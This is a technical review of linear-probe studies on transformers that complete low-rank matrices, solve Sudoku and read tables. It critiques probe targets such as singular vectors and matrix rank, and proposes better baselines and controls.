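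Averages over many inputs hide how a head responds to missing cells, so Gopalani and colleagues also fed the model matrices that all had the same cells missing. On these inputs, head 1 of layer 2 and two similar heads were active mainly in rows with missing cells, where they attended to the one visible cell. Several column heads gave almost no weight to missing cells. Three more heads in layer 2 attended to the column with the longest unbroken run of visible cells. In layer 1, six of the eight heads attended mostly to the middle row and a few other cells, almost regardless of the input. Gopalani and colleagues suggest that these heads prepare the embeddings for later layers.

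Five heads in layers 3 and 4 had no readable pattern, and disabling them barely changed the error. Disabling the structured heads raised the error, by amounts that varied widely between groups.

Like MatrixFormer, some models for tables have row and column structure by design. TabPFNv2, one of three such models in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), treats each cell as a token and alternates between attention within columns and attention within rows.

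### Probing for the contents of a row

Gopalani and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the seven numbers in a cell's row from that cell's hidden state, with missing numbers set to 0. They probed the hidden states after each of the model's 12 layers. Probes on layers 3 and 4 had much lower mean squared error and much higher cosine similarity than probes on the other layers.

The probe target is the masked row, which is a copy of part of the input. A linear probe on the 49 input numbers, with 0 for each missing one, would predict the masked row perfectly, whereas its R² on the complete row is only 0.70. A high score therefore shows that the model has collected a row in one token, but it is not evidence that the model has computed the missing numbers.

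Even an ideal nonlinear probe on the input embeddings could reach an R² of only 1/7, or about 0.14, when predicting the seven numbers in a cell's row. A cell's embedding holds only its own value and position. Whatever that value is, each of the other six numbers is as likely to be positive as negative, so the best guess for each is 0.

A single linear probe shared by all positions would do worse still. The embedding is the sum of a value vector and a position vector, and a linear map acts on each separately, so it cannot put the value in the second slot for cells in column 2 and in the fifth slot for cells in column 5. At best, it can put a seventh of the value in every slot, for an R² of 1/49, or about 0.02.

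Predicting 0 for everything gives a mean squared error of about 0.156 per number (0.7 × 0.222). The ideal probe on the embeddings lowers this only to 0.133.

Any better result has to come from attention. On average, about four of the other six cells in a row are visible. By layer 3, attention must have brought much of their contents into each cell's vector and preserved which column each number came from.

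Preserving the column is harder. Suppose a head adds the embeddings of two cells, one with the value 1 in column 1 and the other with −2 in column 2. It would get the same total from −2 in column 1 and 1 in column 2. The total includes both values and both columns, but not which value belongs to which column.

A transformer can avoid this in at least two ways. Different heads can concentrate on different columns, so that the head that delivers a number indicates its column. Or an earlier feedforward part can combine value and column into a vector that keeps them paired after the addition. Both take some preparation, which may be why the row is easiest to read at layers 3 and 4 rather than right after layer 1.

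After layer 4 the fit gets worse. The loss depends only on how well each token predicts its own cell's value, so keeping a copy of the whole row after using it doesn't lower the loss. Alternatively, the row may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Comparing layers provides a partial control. The probes have the same target and number of coordinates at every layer, so the probe's flexibility can't explain why two layers stand out. A comparison with untrained weights would show how much training contributed. Gopalani and colleagues probed only for rows, but given the column heads, a probe for the contents of a cell's column might also succeed.

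### Probing for the value of a missing cell

Gopalani and colleagues also fitted probes for the true matrix entry and measured their error at the missing cells. The error fell with depth at an uneven rate. They compared the error on fitting and held-out data and found no overfitting. They suggest the uneven rate hints that the layers may carry out successive steps of an optimisation procedure.

The start and end of this curve follow from the design of the model. At the input, every missing cell has the same token embedding, and each cell's positional embedding is the same for every matrix. The input vector for a missing cell therefore gives no information about the matrix, so the probe can only predict the average, 0, and its error is the variance of an entry, about 0.222.

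At the other end, suppose the output head, the part that turns each final hidden state h into a number, is linear:

predicted entry = w·h + b

A linear output head with weights w and bias b is itself a linear probe on the last layer, with exactly the model's own error. A probe fitted with enough data and a small penalty will do about as well or better. The 4-layer model's error on missing cells was about 0.013, and the 12-layer model's overall loss was slightly lower. A linear probe on the last layer is therefore guaranteed to succeed once the model has learned the task. This guarantee would not hold if the output head contained a nonlinear step.

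A gradual fall in probe error across the intermediate layers fits the idea of repeated refinement, but a model that first gathered the row, then the column, and then combined them could produce a similar curve. Alain and Bengio also saw probe error fall almost steadily with depth in an image classifier, so steady improvement alone does not point to an optimisation procedure.

### Sudoku and other grids

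*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) examines row and column contents in more detail, using an 8-layer transformer trained on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. The model solved 97.5% of 150,000 held-out puzzles. Its vocabulary has 729 move tokens, one for each combination of cell and digit, so it has to learn which tokens share a row. Kniazev and Fijalkow probed the token that follows the initial clues, fitting the probes on 5,120 puzzles and testing them on 1,280.

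Probes for whether a given row, column or 3 by 3 box contains a given digit were perfect in the middle layers. Probes for which digit fills a given cell peaked at about 80%. Probes for which digits are still allowed in a cell were perfect in layers 4 to 6.

The rules of Sudoku account for most of this pattern. A digit is allowed in an empty cell if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. A linear classifier can check this by summing three presence indicators and testing whether the total is zero. The indicators do not determine which digit is in which cell, though, because a digit can be present in a cell's row, column and box while the cell is empty.

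The directions of the probes are also good evidence that the model builds its information about cells out of rows, columns and boxes. Suppose that the probe for "3 is allowed in this cell" is the sum of a row vector, a column vector and a box vector, all of equal length and at right angles to one another. Probes for two cells would then have a cosine similarity of 1/3 if the cells share one of these, and 2/3 if they share two. At layer 6, Kniazev and Fijalkow measured averages of about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to 0 for cells that share none. Interventions on these directions also changed the model's moves.

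Probes fitted on any one of layers 4 to 7 worked on the other three without refitting, but probes from layers 1 to 3 failed on all later layers. So in both the Sudoku model and the matrix BERT, probes can read the contents of a row only after a few layers. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied one trained model and did not determine when this structure arises during training.

*Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) applies linear probes to transformers that predict cellular automata, grids whose cells change according to the states of their neighbours. In models with dedicated heads, the probes could decode a cell's neighbourhood, the set of cells that determines its next value, after the first attention layer. They could decode the distribution over its possible next values after the second. The order is the same as in BERT, with the model gathering the relevant cells before it computes an answer from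 them.

### Positions in language models

Language models also track positions in lists and tables. In one example from *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B receives a medal table and a question about which nation won the most golds. In its middle layers, attention concentrates on the cell "China" and the column header "Gold".

In the list experiment by Enouen and Galhotra, accuracy at reading an item's place among 20 fell from 94.8% to 82.7% when the model encoded position only in layers with a short attention window. A model with the same short windows that encoded position in every layer scored 91.6%, so the short windows account for about 3 points of the loss and the missing position encoding for the other 9. The gap between the first two models persisted after further training on longer texts, at 94.9% against 83.9%.

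*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) offers a closer parallel to a matrix cell. It uses short texts that state several facts about several people, such as where Sean was born and where he lives now, followed by the same for Jose. These facts fit in a table with a row for each person and a column for each relation. Jose's current city, Berlin, is in row 2, column 2.

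Dai and colleagues took the hidden state of each answer word at layer 15 of Llama 3 8B and predicted the word's row and column numbers with partial least squares, a form of linear regression that first reduces the hidden state to the few directions that vary most with the targets. The fit was close to perfect with two to five directions, and plotting the two strongest gave a rough grid of entities against relations. A probe with so few directions can memorise little, and they also included controls with random labels.

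Random labels do not rule out that a probe is picking up word position instead of column number, since the two rise together in a text that always lists facts in the same order. Dai and colleagues therefore kept the first person's facts in order and shuffled or deleted facts about the later people. Each relation kept the column number it had when it was introduced. Probes fitted on the altered texts and tested on the originals, or the reverse, reached an R² of around 0.8. Thirteen other arrangements of people and relations gave about 0.95. The model thus seems to store something close to a column index, though the lower score on the altered texts means word order may have some influence.

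Their evidence for a common structure across topics is weaker. Probes fitted on texts about one topic transferred unevenly to others, and transfer improved when Dai and colleagues shifted the hidden states by the average difference between topics. According to their formula, they compute this shift separately for each pair of row and column numbers. The shift therefore depends on the labels the probe is supposed to predict, so transfer should improve somewhat even if the topics share no structure.

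### Storing a value together with its place

A row is useful to the model only if each value stays attached to its column. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that networks do this with tensor product representations, an older proposal from cognitive science. Each item is a filler, each place is a role, and both have vectors. The network multiplies each filler by its role and adds up the products:

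h = Σ_k f_k r_kᵀ

Here f_k is the vector for the value in column k (the filler), r_k is the vector for column k (the role), and f_k r_kᵀ is the matrix of all products of their coordinates. Multiplying h by an unbinding vector u_j recovers the filler f_j if r_j·u_j = 1 and r_k·u_j = 0 for every other column k. Such a u_j exists for every column if the role vectors are linearly independent.

In the simplest case, the filler is the number itself. Take a row with two columns, with roles r₁ = (1, 1) and r₂ = (1, −1). The row (1, −2) becomes

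1·(1, 1) − 2·(1, −1) = (−1, 3)

The unbinding vectors u₁ = (½, ½) and u₂ = (½, −½) recover the values 1 and −2. The swapped row (−2, 1) gives a different sum, (−1, −3), so the sum preserves which value belongs to which column. If both columns had the same role vector, the two rows would give the same sum and this information would be lost.

Unbinding is a linear operation, so it is also a linear probe. In this account, the row-contents probe on the BERT works because its weights act as seven unbinding vectors. Zhang and McCoy built probes from this account. They fitted a filler-role code to a network's hidden states, allowing for an additional linear transformation. They then inverted that transformation, unbound the role and compared the result with the known fillers.

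Zhang and McCoy tested the method on small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. The fitted codes had an average R² of 0.94. When they replaced a network's hidden state with its fitted code, the network still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. The constructed probes performed about as well as trained ones and did badly at the same positions. In some of the networks, a filler-role code therefore reproduces the behaviour even where a linear probe cannot fully read the sequence. This can happen, for example, when the additional transformation compresses the products into fewer coordinates and cannot be fully undone.

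The evidence for transformers comes from sentences of a fixed form, such as "the actor will see the chef", with the subject, verb and object as roles. The fitted codes reached an R² above 0.90 for three sentence-embedding models and above 0.60 for three language models. Zhang and McCoy chose the fillers and roles by hand and did not test matrices.

The row-contents probe on the BERT can't settle whether the account applies there, because seven unrelated directions, one for each column, would give the same score. The account also requires a value to have the same filler in every column, so that the code for 0.44 in column 2 carries over to column 5. A researcher could test this by leaving some value-column pairs out of the fit and predicting them from the rest. Zhang and McCoy ran an exploratory test of this kind on their own tasks, and the fitted codes generalised to the pairs they had left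 out.

The same scheme extends to a whole matrix, with a role vector for every row and every column. If the fillers are the numbers themselves, a single hidden state would hold RᵀXC, where the rows of R and C are the role vectors. Since X = UVᵀ, this equals (RᵀU)(CᵀV)ᵀ, so the stored table has rank at most 2, like X. A model that used this could represent each row with two factor values instead of seven entries.

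## Low-rank factors and singular vectors

If a hidden state stores a row of a rank-2 matrix as two factor values, a probe for those values needs to know which two to look for. The equation X = UVᵀ does not settle this. For any invertible r by r matrix G, we can multiply U by G and V by the transposed inverse of G, and the product stays the same:

(UG)(VG⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = U·G·G⁻¹·Vᵀ = UVᵀ

For rank 1, G is a single number, and this is the freedom to double U and halve V. For rank 2, G has four entries, so it can also mix the two columns of U. Here is a small case:

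```
  U          V          X = UVᵀ
 1  0       1  0       1  2  0
 0  1       2  1       0  1  1
 1  1       0  1       1  3  1

  UG        VG⁻ᵀ       the same X
 1  1       1  0       1  2  0
 0  1       1  1       0  1  1
 1  2      -1  1       1  3  1
```

G adds the first column of U to the second. Row 3 of X has the factor values (1, 1) before this change and (1, 2) after it, and X gives no basis for choosing between them.

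The singular value decomposition removes most of this freedom. It writes X as a sum of terms σ_k·u_k·v_kᵀ. The left singular vectors u_k are unit vectors at right angles to one another, as are the right singular vectors v_k, and the singular values σ_k run from largest to smallest. *σ-PCA* (2023) explains that the decomposition is unique except for signs if the singular values all differ, and that if two are equal, their vectors can also rotate freely within the plane they span. The signs are not fixed because flipping both u_k and v_k leaves their term unchanged. The first left singular vector of the rank-1 matrix from the matrix completion example can be either (0.41, 0.41, −0.82) or (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82).

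Eigenvectors, the vectors that a square matrix only scales, have the same problem. The left singular vectors of X are the eigenvectors of XXᵀ. Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning*, note that k eigenvectors have 2ᵏ possible sign choices. They also found that 64% of the molecular graphs in a standard chemistry dataset have a repeated eigenvalue.

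Exact ties between singular values almost never happen in random matrices, but near ties cause similar problems. The 2 by 2 diagonal matrix with entries 1.01 and 1 has first left singular vector (1, 0). Swapping the two entries changes each by only 0.01, the spacing between the BERT model's number tokens, but turns the vector by 90 degrees, to (0, 1).

### Three ways to set up the probe

When the entries of U and V are random numbers symmetric around zero, as in the BERT's data, a single probe trained across many matrices to predict the U that generated each one cannot reach an R² above 0 on new matrices. The pairs (U, V) and (−U, −V) produce the same X and are equally likely. The hidden state depends only on the input, so it is the same for both pairs, while the targets are opposite. The prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which is zero. This holds even if the probe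 is nonlinear and the model has computed the factors perfectly.

Fitting a separate probe to each matrix avoids this. The probe's examples are the rows of one matrix, and its target for row i is U_i, the i-th row of U. If the weights W predict U, then WG predicts UG, so the probe can fit the targets whichever G the data has. The ridge formula makes this adjustment automatically, since replacing Y by YG replaces W by WG. The drawback is that each probe has few examples, only seven for a 7 by 7 matrix, so this approach suits large matrices much better than the BERT's.

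The researcher can also choose a target that does not depend on G. The column space of X is the set of all weighted sums of its columns, and the projection matrix

P = U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ

turns any vector into the nearest vector in that space. Putting UG in place of U gives

UG(GᵀUᵀUG)⁻¹GᵀUᵀ = UG·G⁻¹(UᵀU)⁻¹G⁻ᵀ·GᵀUᵀ = P

In the small case, both versions of U lead to the same projection:

```
       2  -1   1
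1/3 × -1   2   1
       1   1   2
```

Each row of P holds the weights that rebuild the corresponding row of X from all the rows of X. Row 3 of X is one third of row 1, plus one third of row 2, plus two thirds of itself.

If the columns of U are orthonormal, P simplifies to UUᵀ. *Laplacian Canonization* (2023) proves that any two orthonormal bases of the same space give the same product. Lim and colleagues use this product as the input to a neural network and prove that any continuous function of the columns that does not depend on the choice of basis is a function of UUᵀ alone. For a single singular vector u, the product is uuᵀ, which stays the same if u is replaced by −u.

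A linear probe for the projection P would have a baseline R² of 0 on the raw input numbers. Changing U to −U while keeping V turns X into −X and leaves P unchanged, so no entry of X is linearly correlated with P. An R² above 0 on a hidden state would need some nonlinear processing, but that processing could be trivial because the token embeddings already record each number's absolute value.

### Row factors in MatrixFormer

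Saha and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each matrix. Their MatrixFormer adds learned tokens around the grid of cells, 12 for every row and 12 for every column. These summary tokens start with no data and collect it through attention, and the model discards them before it makes its predictions.

For the test, Saha and colleagues generated matrices X = UVᵀ with normally distributed factors and left 40% of the cells visible. They joined each row's 12 summary tokens into one vector of 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers and fitted a ridge regression from that vector to the row's true factor values. They measured R² on held-out rows using eight-fold cross-validation over rows. They tried three ratios of rank to matrix size, with 30 matrices for each.

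Before any attention, the R² was zero because the summary tokens were identical for every row. After the last block, it was 0.99 when the rank was 1/64 of the matrix size, 0.97 at 1/32 and 0.86 at 1/16. The column tokens gave 0.99, 0.98 and 0.87 for the column factors. MatrixFormer divides each column by the standard deviation of its visible entries, so the target for column j was V_j divided by that standard deviation. This scaling does not affect the row factors.

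The probe has far more coordinates than examples, since a matrix of size 128 leaves only 112 rows for fitting. Two checks by Saha and colleagues show that overfitting does not explain the result. When they shuffled the factors among the rows, the R² on held-out rows fell to between −0.03 and −0.01. They also set one ninth of the rows aside before choosing the penalty and the scaling, and the scores on those rows were almost the same as the original scores.

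The score also fell as the rank rose at a fixed ratio of rank to matrix size. At a ratio of 1/16, it was 0.93 for rank 4 (size 64) and 0.73 for rank 16 (size 256).

### What the visible row already contains

Saha and colleagues describe the factors as something MatrixFormer recovers without ever having been trained to. Their controls show that the summary tokens contain information about the factors, but not how much of it the model had to compute. Within one matrix V is fixed, and a complete row determines its own factor values by a linear formula:

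U_i = X_i·V(VᵀV)⁻¹

In the small case, row 3 of X is (1, 3, 1), and the formula returns (1, 1). A probe fitted to enough complete rows of one matrix could learn this map from the raw numbers, without a neural network.

Hiding 60% of the cells weakens this shortcut less than one might expect. Take a rank-1 matrix whose columns have been scaled so that every entry of V is 1 or −1. Fill the missing cells with 0, multiply each cell by its column's sign, and add up the row. The total is U_i times the number of visible cells. A linear probe cannot count the visible cells, so it divides by a fixed number close to the average count, and its only error comes from rows that have more or fewer visible cells than usual. With a visible share p and n columns, the smallest possible error as a fraction of the target's variance is

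(1 − p) / (1 − p + pn)

For rank r, the same formula holds approximately with n/r in place of n. With p = 0.4 and r/n = 1/64, the error is 0.6/(0.6 + 25.6), or 0.023, so the best linear probe on the zero-filled row reaches an R² of about 0.98.

That figure assumes a probe fitted to unlimited rows. A probe fitted to seven eighths of the rows would do slightly worse. The last column below gives an estimate of its score from a standard large-sample approximation for ridge regression, which treats the inputs as normally distributed.

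| Rank ÷ size | Row summary tokens, measured R² | Best linear probe on the zero-filled row, calculated | Ridge fit on seven eighths of those rows, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 1/32 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 1/16 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Saha and colleagues do not report a ridge fit on the zero-filled row. The R² of zero before attention is not a substitute, because the summary tokens contain nothing from the row at that stage. If the estimates are roughly right, a probe on the raw data would score close to a probe on the summary tokens at every ratio. Tokens that contained only a copy of the visible row would then score nearly as well as tokens that contained its factors.

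The fall with rank is more informative. The calculated score depends on the ratio of rank to size and hardly at all on size itself, so at a ratio of 1/16 it stays near 0.91 for every matrix. The summary tokens score slightly higher than that at size 64 (0.93) and far lower at size 256 (0.73). The data would have allowed a perfect score at both sizes. At size 256, a row has about 102 visible cells and only 16 unknown factor values, which is enough to solve for the row factor exactly if V is known. MatrixFormer's training matrices included ranks well above 16. The shortfall could mean that the model recovers the factors less fully at higher rank, or that 224 rows are too few to find 16 directions among 9,216 coordinates.

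The probe should need fewer rows for fitting if the tokens encode a row's factors than if they hold a copy of the row. If the tokens hold mainly the r factor values, in the model's own basis, the probe only has to find G, and a few more than r rows should be enough. If they hold a copy of the row, the probe has to learn a weight for every column, which takes far more rows. Saha and colleagues could test this on their existing data by fitting the probe on fewer rows.

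*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes a more general case for such tests. If a network turns its input into enough nonlinear features, a linear probe can read almost any smooth quantity from them, even when most of the variation in the features has nothing to do with that quantity. The paper recommends also predicting the representation from the quantity. For MatrixFormer, this would mean predicting the 9,216 numbers from the row's factor values and measuring how much of their variation the factors explain. The paper also recommends checking whether a probe transfers to new conditions. A factor probe transferred to another matrix would need a new G, but for rank 2 that means fitting only four numbers, compared with thousands for a new probe.

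### Four groups of rows

In a second experiment, Saha and colleagues used clustering instead of a probe. They built one 64 by 64 matrix from four groups of 16 rows. The rows in each group were copies of one random row, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. They shuffled the rows, hid 60% of the cells, and passed the matrix through MatrixFormer. At each layer, they averaged the cell vectors in each row and sorted the 64 averages into four clusters with k-means, which uses no labels.

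They compared the clusters with the true groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The index rose from −0.014 before attention to 1.000 after the last block, and the clusters were already correct after layer 5. K-means received only the number of groups, so the result can't come from a flexible probe fitting its labels.

The low starting score makes the task look harder than it is. Before attention, MatrixFormer's cell vectors hold a value but no column position, so averaging them loses which value was in which column. The zero-filled rows still contain that information. In those rows, two group centres lie about 4.5 apart, and a row differs from its own centre by only about 0.7 along the line between them, so k-means on the raw rows would probably find most of the groups too. The experiment shows that MatrixFormer combines a row's values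 in a form that keeps similar rows close, but it covers only one matrix and doesn't compare the result with k-means on the raw rows.

### The BERT and the first singular vector

Gopalani and colleagues fitted a linear probe at every position and layer of the 12-layer version of their BERT to predict the seven entries of the complete matrix's first left singular vector. The mean squared error was too large to count as success. The average absolute cosine similarity, which ignores the sign, was not much above 0.3, which is what two random vectors in seven dimensions would give (the exact average is 5/16, or 0.3125). In the text they call the attempt inconclusive, but they head the plot with the stronger claim that the model does not encode singular vectors.

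The experiment doesn't show whether the vector is missing from the hidden states or the target is flawed, so what follows is reasoning, not a finding.

There are good reasons to suspect that the problem lies in the probe's target. Gopalani and colleagues used one probe for all matrices and do not mention a rule for choosing the sign of u. Software returns the same sign each time for the same matrix, but that sign depends on details of its arithmetic that there is no reason to expect the BERT to reproduce. Suppose the hidden state held u perfectly, but with a sign that matched the software's only half the time. The best linear probe would then predict zero, and a fitted probe would make small predictions in arbitrary directions because of sampling noise. The absolute cosine would be near 0.31 even though the hidden state contained u. Ignoring the sign in the score doesn't help, because the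 probe was already fitted to signed targets.

Fixing the sign by a rule, such as making the first entry positive, would make the target well defined but not continuous. If u and v in the rank-1 matrix uvᵀ both rotate slowly by half a turn, the matrix ends up where it began, since (−u)(−v)ᵀ = uvᵀ, but u has become −u. Under any sign rule, the target vector must therefore jump somewhere along the way, and a linear probe would need a hidden state that jumps at the same place. A sign rule also doesn't help when the two singular values are nearly equal, because a rounding error can then turn the vector by a large angle.

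The other possibility is that the BERT does not compute singular vectors because it doesn't need them. The formula for filling a missing cell from other cells in its row and column does not use them. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) studies a version of the task in which the whole lower right block of a low-rank matrix is missing. If the upper left block A has the same rank as the full matrix, the missing block is B·A⁺·C, where B is the block below A, C is the block to its right, and A⁺ is a generalised inverse of A. Multiplying by A⁺ corresponds to dividing by the crossing cell in the rank-1 formula, and the calculation does not use u. Filling a cell also requires only the weights for its own row, whereas the probe had to predict all seven numbers from every cell.

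Transformers can learn to produce such vectors when trained to do so. Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, trained one to find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of symmetric 5 by 5 matrices. Because eigenvectors have arbitrary signs, Charton checked at test time whether the predicted ones diagonalized the matrix to within 5%, rather than comparing them with a stored answer. The model passed on 92.0% of 50,000 test matrices. Its eigenvalues, which have no sign ambiguity, were within 1% of the true values in 99.9% of cases. With 6 by 6 matrices the success rate fell to 43%, but the eigenvalues were still right in 99.6% of cases. Charton traces almost all the failures to eigenvectors that were not quite at right angles to one another, so the arbitrary signs probably did not cause the difficulty.

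He, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers*, prove that a transformer with suitable weights can approximate the power method, a standard way to find the leading eigenvector of XXᵀ. The method starts from a vector, multiplies it by XXᵀ, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The result's overlap with the eigenvector has the same sign as the starting vector's. Their theorem assumes that the starting overlap is positive, which fixes the sign, and that the eigenvalues are all different. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) allows the largest eigenvalue to repeat, so the task is to predict "a leading principal component" rather than a particular one.

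*A Graph Laplacian Eigenvector-based Pre-training Method for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses a training loss that allows for the ambiguity in eigenvectors. For a known matrix L with eigenvalue λ, one part of the loss is the length of Lû − λû. This is zero whenever the prediction û is an eigenvector for λ, regardless of its sign or, if several eigenvectors share λ, its direction in the space they span. A second part rewards predictions that together span the right space, and neither part compares û with a stored vector.

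The BERT probe could use the same idea. Instead of fitting Wh to u, where h is the hidden state, a researcher could fit W so that (Wh)(Wh)ᵀ matches uuᵀ. The sign of u then has no effect, so W can recover the vector even if the model's choice of sign differs from the one in the labels. An ordinary linear probe fitted to the entries of uuᵀ could miss the vector, because each entry is a product of two entries of u. If, at every layer, the new probe also scored no better on the trained BERT than on one with random weights, that would be much stronger evidence that the model does not encode the vector.

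Even then, the evidence would cover only encodings that such a probe can read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* adds that a linear probe can fail even on a representation that is linear in its factors. This can happen under superposition, where a network represents more features in a vector than the vector has coordinates, so the features overlap.

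## The rank of the input matrix

Singular vectors are awkward probe targets partly because a matrix does not determine their signs. Rank avoids this problem, since every matrix has exactly one rank. But rank is still a harder target for a linear probe than the contents of a row, because attention only has to collect a row's visible numbers from the input, whereas the rank depends on the relationships among all the entries.

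### Why the raw entries do not help

In the BERT's data, X and −X are equally likely, and they have the same rank. For any entry X_ij this gives

E[X_ij · rank(X)] = E[−X_ij · rank(−X)] = −E[X_ij · rank(X)]

The correlation between each entry and the rank equals its own negative, so it is zero. With unlimited data, ridge regression therefore gives every entry a weight of zero. The best linear predictor under squared error is a constant, the average rank, and its R² is 0. Hiding random cells by replacing them with 0 does not change this.

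The smallest example is the set of sixteen 2 by 2 matrices whose entries a, b (top row) and c, d (bottom row) are all +1 or −1. Such a matrix has rank 1 if ad = bc and rank 2 otherwise. Since ad and bc are each +1 or −1, they are equal exactly when abcd = +1. The rank is therefore a parity: it is 1 when the number of −1 entries is even and 2 when it is odd.

| Entries equal to +1 | Sum of entries | Number of matrices | Rank |
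|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of the matrices have rank 1 and eight have rank 2, and no linear rule separates the two classes. Suppose a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant were positive for every rank-2 matrix and negative for every rank-1 matrix. Within each class, each entry is +1 as often as −1, so the entries cancel when we sum the rule's outputs over the class, leaving eight times the constant. The constant would then have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

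A linear rule can still beat guessing. The rule "rank 2 if the entries sum to 2 or more" is right for four of the five matrices it labels rank 2 and seven of the eleven it labels rank 1, for a total of 11 out of 16, or 69%. No linear rule does better. A rank probe that scores 65% on two equally common classes may therefore reflect nothing more than a weighted sum of the raw entries.

Held-out testing can also mislead here. If we fit a least-squares probe to the raw entries of 15 of the 16 matrices and test it on the one left out, it gets the rank wrong whichever matrix we leave out. The full set has no linear trend, so removing one matrix leaves a slight trend away from that matrix's rank.

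A hidden state can determine the rank without a linear probe being able to read it, as with the product target in the four-point example. The determinant ad − bc is 0 for the eight rank-1 matrices, 2 for four of the rank-2 matrices and −2 for the other four. A linear probe for rank on the determinant alone therefore has an R² of 0, and the best cut-off classifies 12 of the 16 matrices correctly.

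Parity is a linear function in arithmetic modulo 2. If we write 0 for +1 and 1 for −1, the rank depends on the sum of the four bits modulo 2.

Gaussian elimination can therefore find which bits matter from a number of examples proportional to the input length, as *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes. But the same paper gives hardness results for training one-hidden-layer neural networks on such functions.

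### What a successful rank probe would show

If a linear probe on the BERT's hidden states predicted the rank of held-out matrices well, the network must have applied some nonlinear step, since the raw entries give an R² of 0. That step need not come from training. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) points out that even a randomly initialised layer makes every function of the input linearly readable when there are few possible inputs compared with the width of the embedding. A random nonlinear layer with a few dozen outputs would do this for the 16 small matrices. There are far too many possible 7 by 7 matrices for that, but an untrained copy of the network is still a necessary control.

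The size of a matrix's entries also depends on its rank. In the BERT's data, an entry's variance is r/9 for rank r, or about 0.11, 0.22 and 0.33 for ranks 1, 2 and 3. In an equal mix of complete 7 by 7 matrices of these ranks, a matrix's average squared entry predicts its rank with an R² of about 0.53, by a direct calculation from the uniform factors. The trained token embeddings already encode absolute values, so a single attention layer that averaged over the cells could make much of this signal available to a probe. Dividing each matrix by the typical size of its entries before rounding would remove most of the signal, and a probe on the absolute values alone would then measure what is left.

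The sensible target for the probe is the rank of the matrix before its entries are rounded. Rounding the entries of a rank-2 matrix to two decimals usually produces a matrix of rank 7, because the rounding errors follow no pattern. Saha and colleagues note that for one of MatrixFormer's data generators, the number of columns in the factors is only an upper bound on the rank before rounding.

If a probe beat the untrained network and the size baseline on a well-defined target, it would mean that training had combined the entries nonlinearly into a form from which a weighted sum gives the rank. This would be a stronger finding than success with a row probe, but it would not show whether the model's output depends on the rank.

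### No direct test so far

No published study appears to have trained a linear probe to predict the rank of the input matrix from a transformer's hidden states. Gopalani and colleagues probed for row contents, missing entries and singular vectors. Every matrix in their main data has rank 2, apart from rare chance exceptions, so a rank probe would have had the same target almost every time.

They studied how rank affects learning by training a separate 12-layer, 12-head model for each of ranks 1, 2 and 3 on 10 by 10 matrices. The sudden drop in loss came in order of rank, and the final loss grew about tenfold with each increase in rank, from roughly 0.00002 for rank 1 to 0.002 for rank 3. Extending this trend gives a loss of about 0.02 for rank 4, which is consistent with the model's failure to reach a low error there.

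The order could arise even if the models did not represent rank, because higher-rank matrices are harder to complete. Completing an n × n matrix of rank r requires at least 2nr − r² visible cells, which is 19 for rank 1, 36 for rank 2, 51 for rank 3 and 64 for rank 4. With 30% of the cells hidden, 70 are visible on average. That is only six more than the minimum for rank 4, and about one rank-4 matrix in twelve has fewer visible cells than the minimum.

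Each model was trained on matrices of a single rank, so it never had to distinguish between ranks. The experiment also cannot show whether a single model learns low ranks before high ones. Gopalani and colleagues trained on only one mixture, which combined matrices of different sizes, all of rank 1.

A model trained on several ranks at once would benefit from inferring the rank, since the rule for filling a cell depends on it. Three visible entries are enough for rank 1, while the rank-2 formula uses eight. MatrixFormer is such a model, with training matrices ranging from rank 1 to well over 100. Saha and colleagues probed it for row and column factors, with the rank known in advance, but not for the rank itself.

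In *LinAlg-Bench*, Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq (2026) asked ten language models, since superseded, for the rank of 3 by 3, 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 matrices without access to code. Accuracy on rank declined gradually with matrix size, whereas accuracy on determinants fell abruptly at 5 by 5. Agarwal and colleagues also used an automated pipeline to tag the first wrong step in each incorrect response, but did not examine the models' internal states. A probe on the last hidden state before a correct answer would succeed almost by construction, much like a probe on the BERT's last layer. Probing the hidden states before the model writes out any steps would be more informative.

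### A network that detects vanishing powers

The closest result for input matrices comes from a network whose task involves rank, although rank is not the output. In *An Encoder-Transformer Architecture for Recognition of the Jordan Structure of a Matrix*, Trojanowski and Wojtylak (2026) trained this network on matrices whose eigenvalues are all zero, apart from added noise. Without the noise, a change of coordinates turns any such matrix into one with Jordan blocks along its diagonal. A Jordan block here is a square matrix with ones just above its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

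The ranks of the matrix's powers determine the block sizes:

number of blocks of size k or more = rank(Aᵏ⁻¹) − rank(Aᵏ)

For a 3 by 3 matrix that is one block of size 3, the ranks of A⁰, A¹, A² and A³ are 3, 2, 1 and 0. For a block of size 2 next to a block of size 1, they are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The size of the largest block is the smallest k for which Aᵏ is zero.

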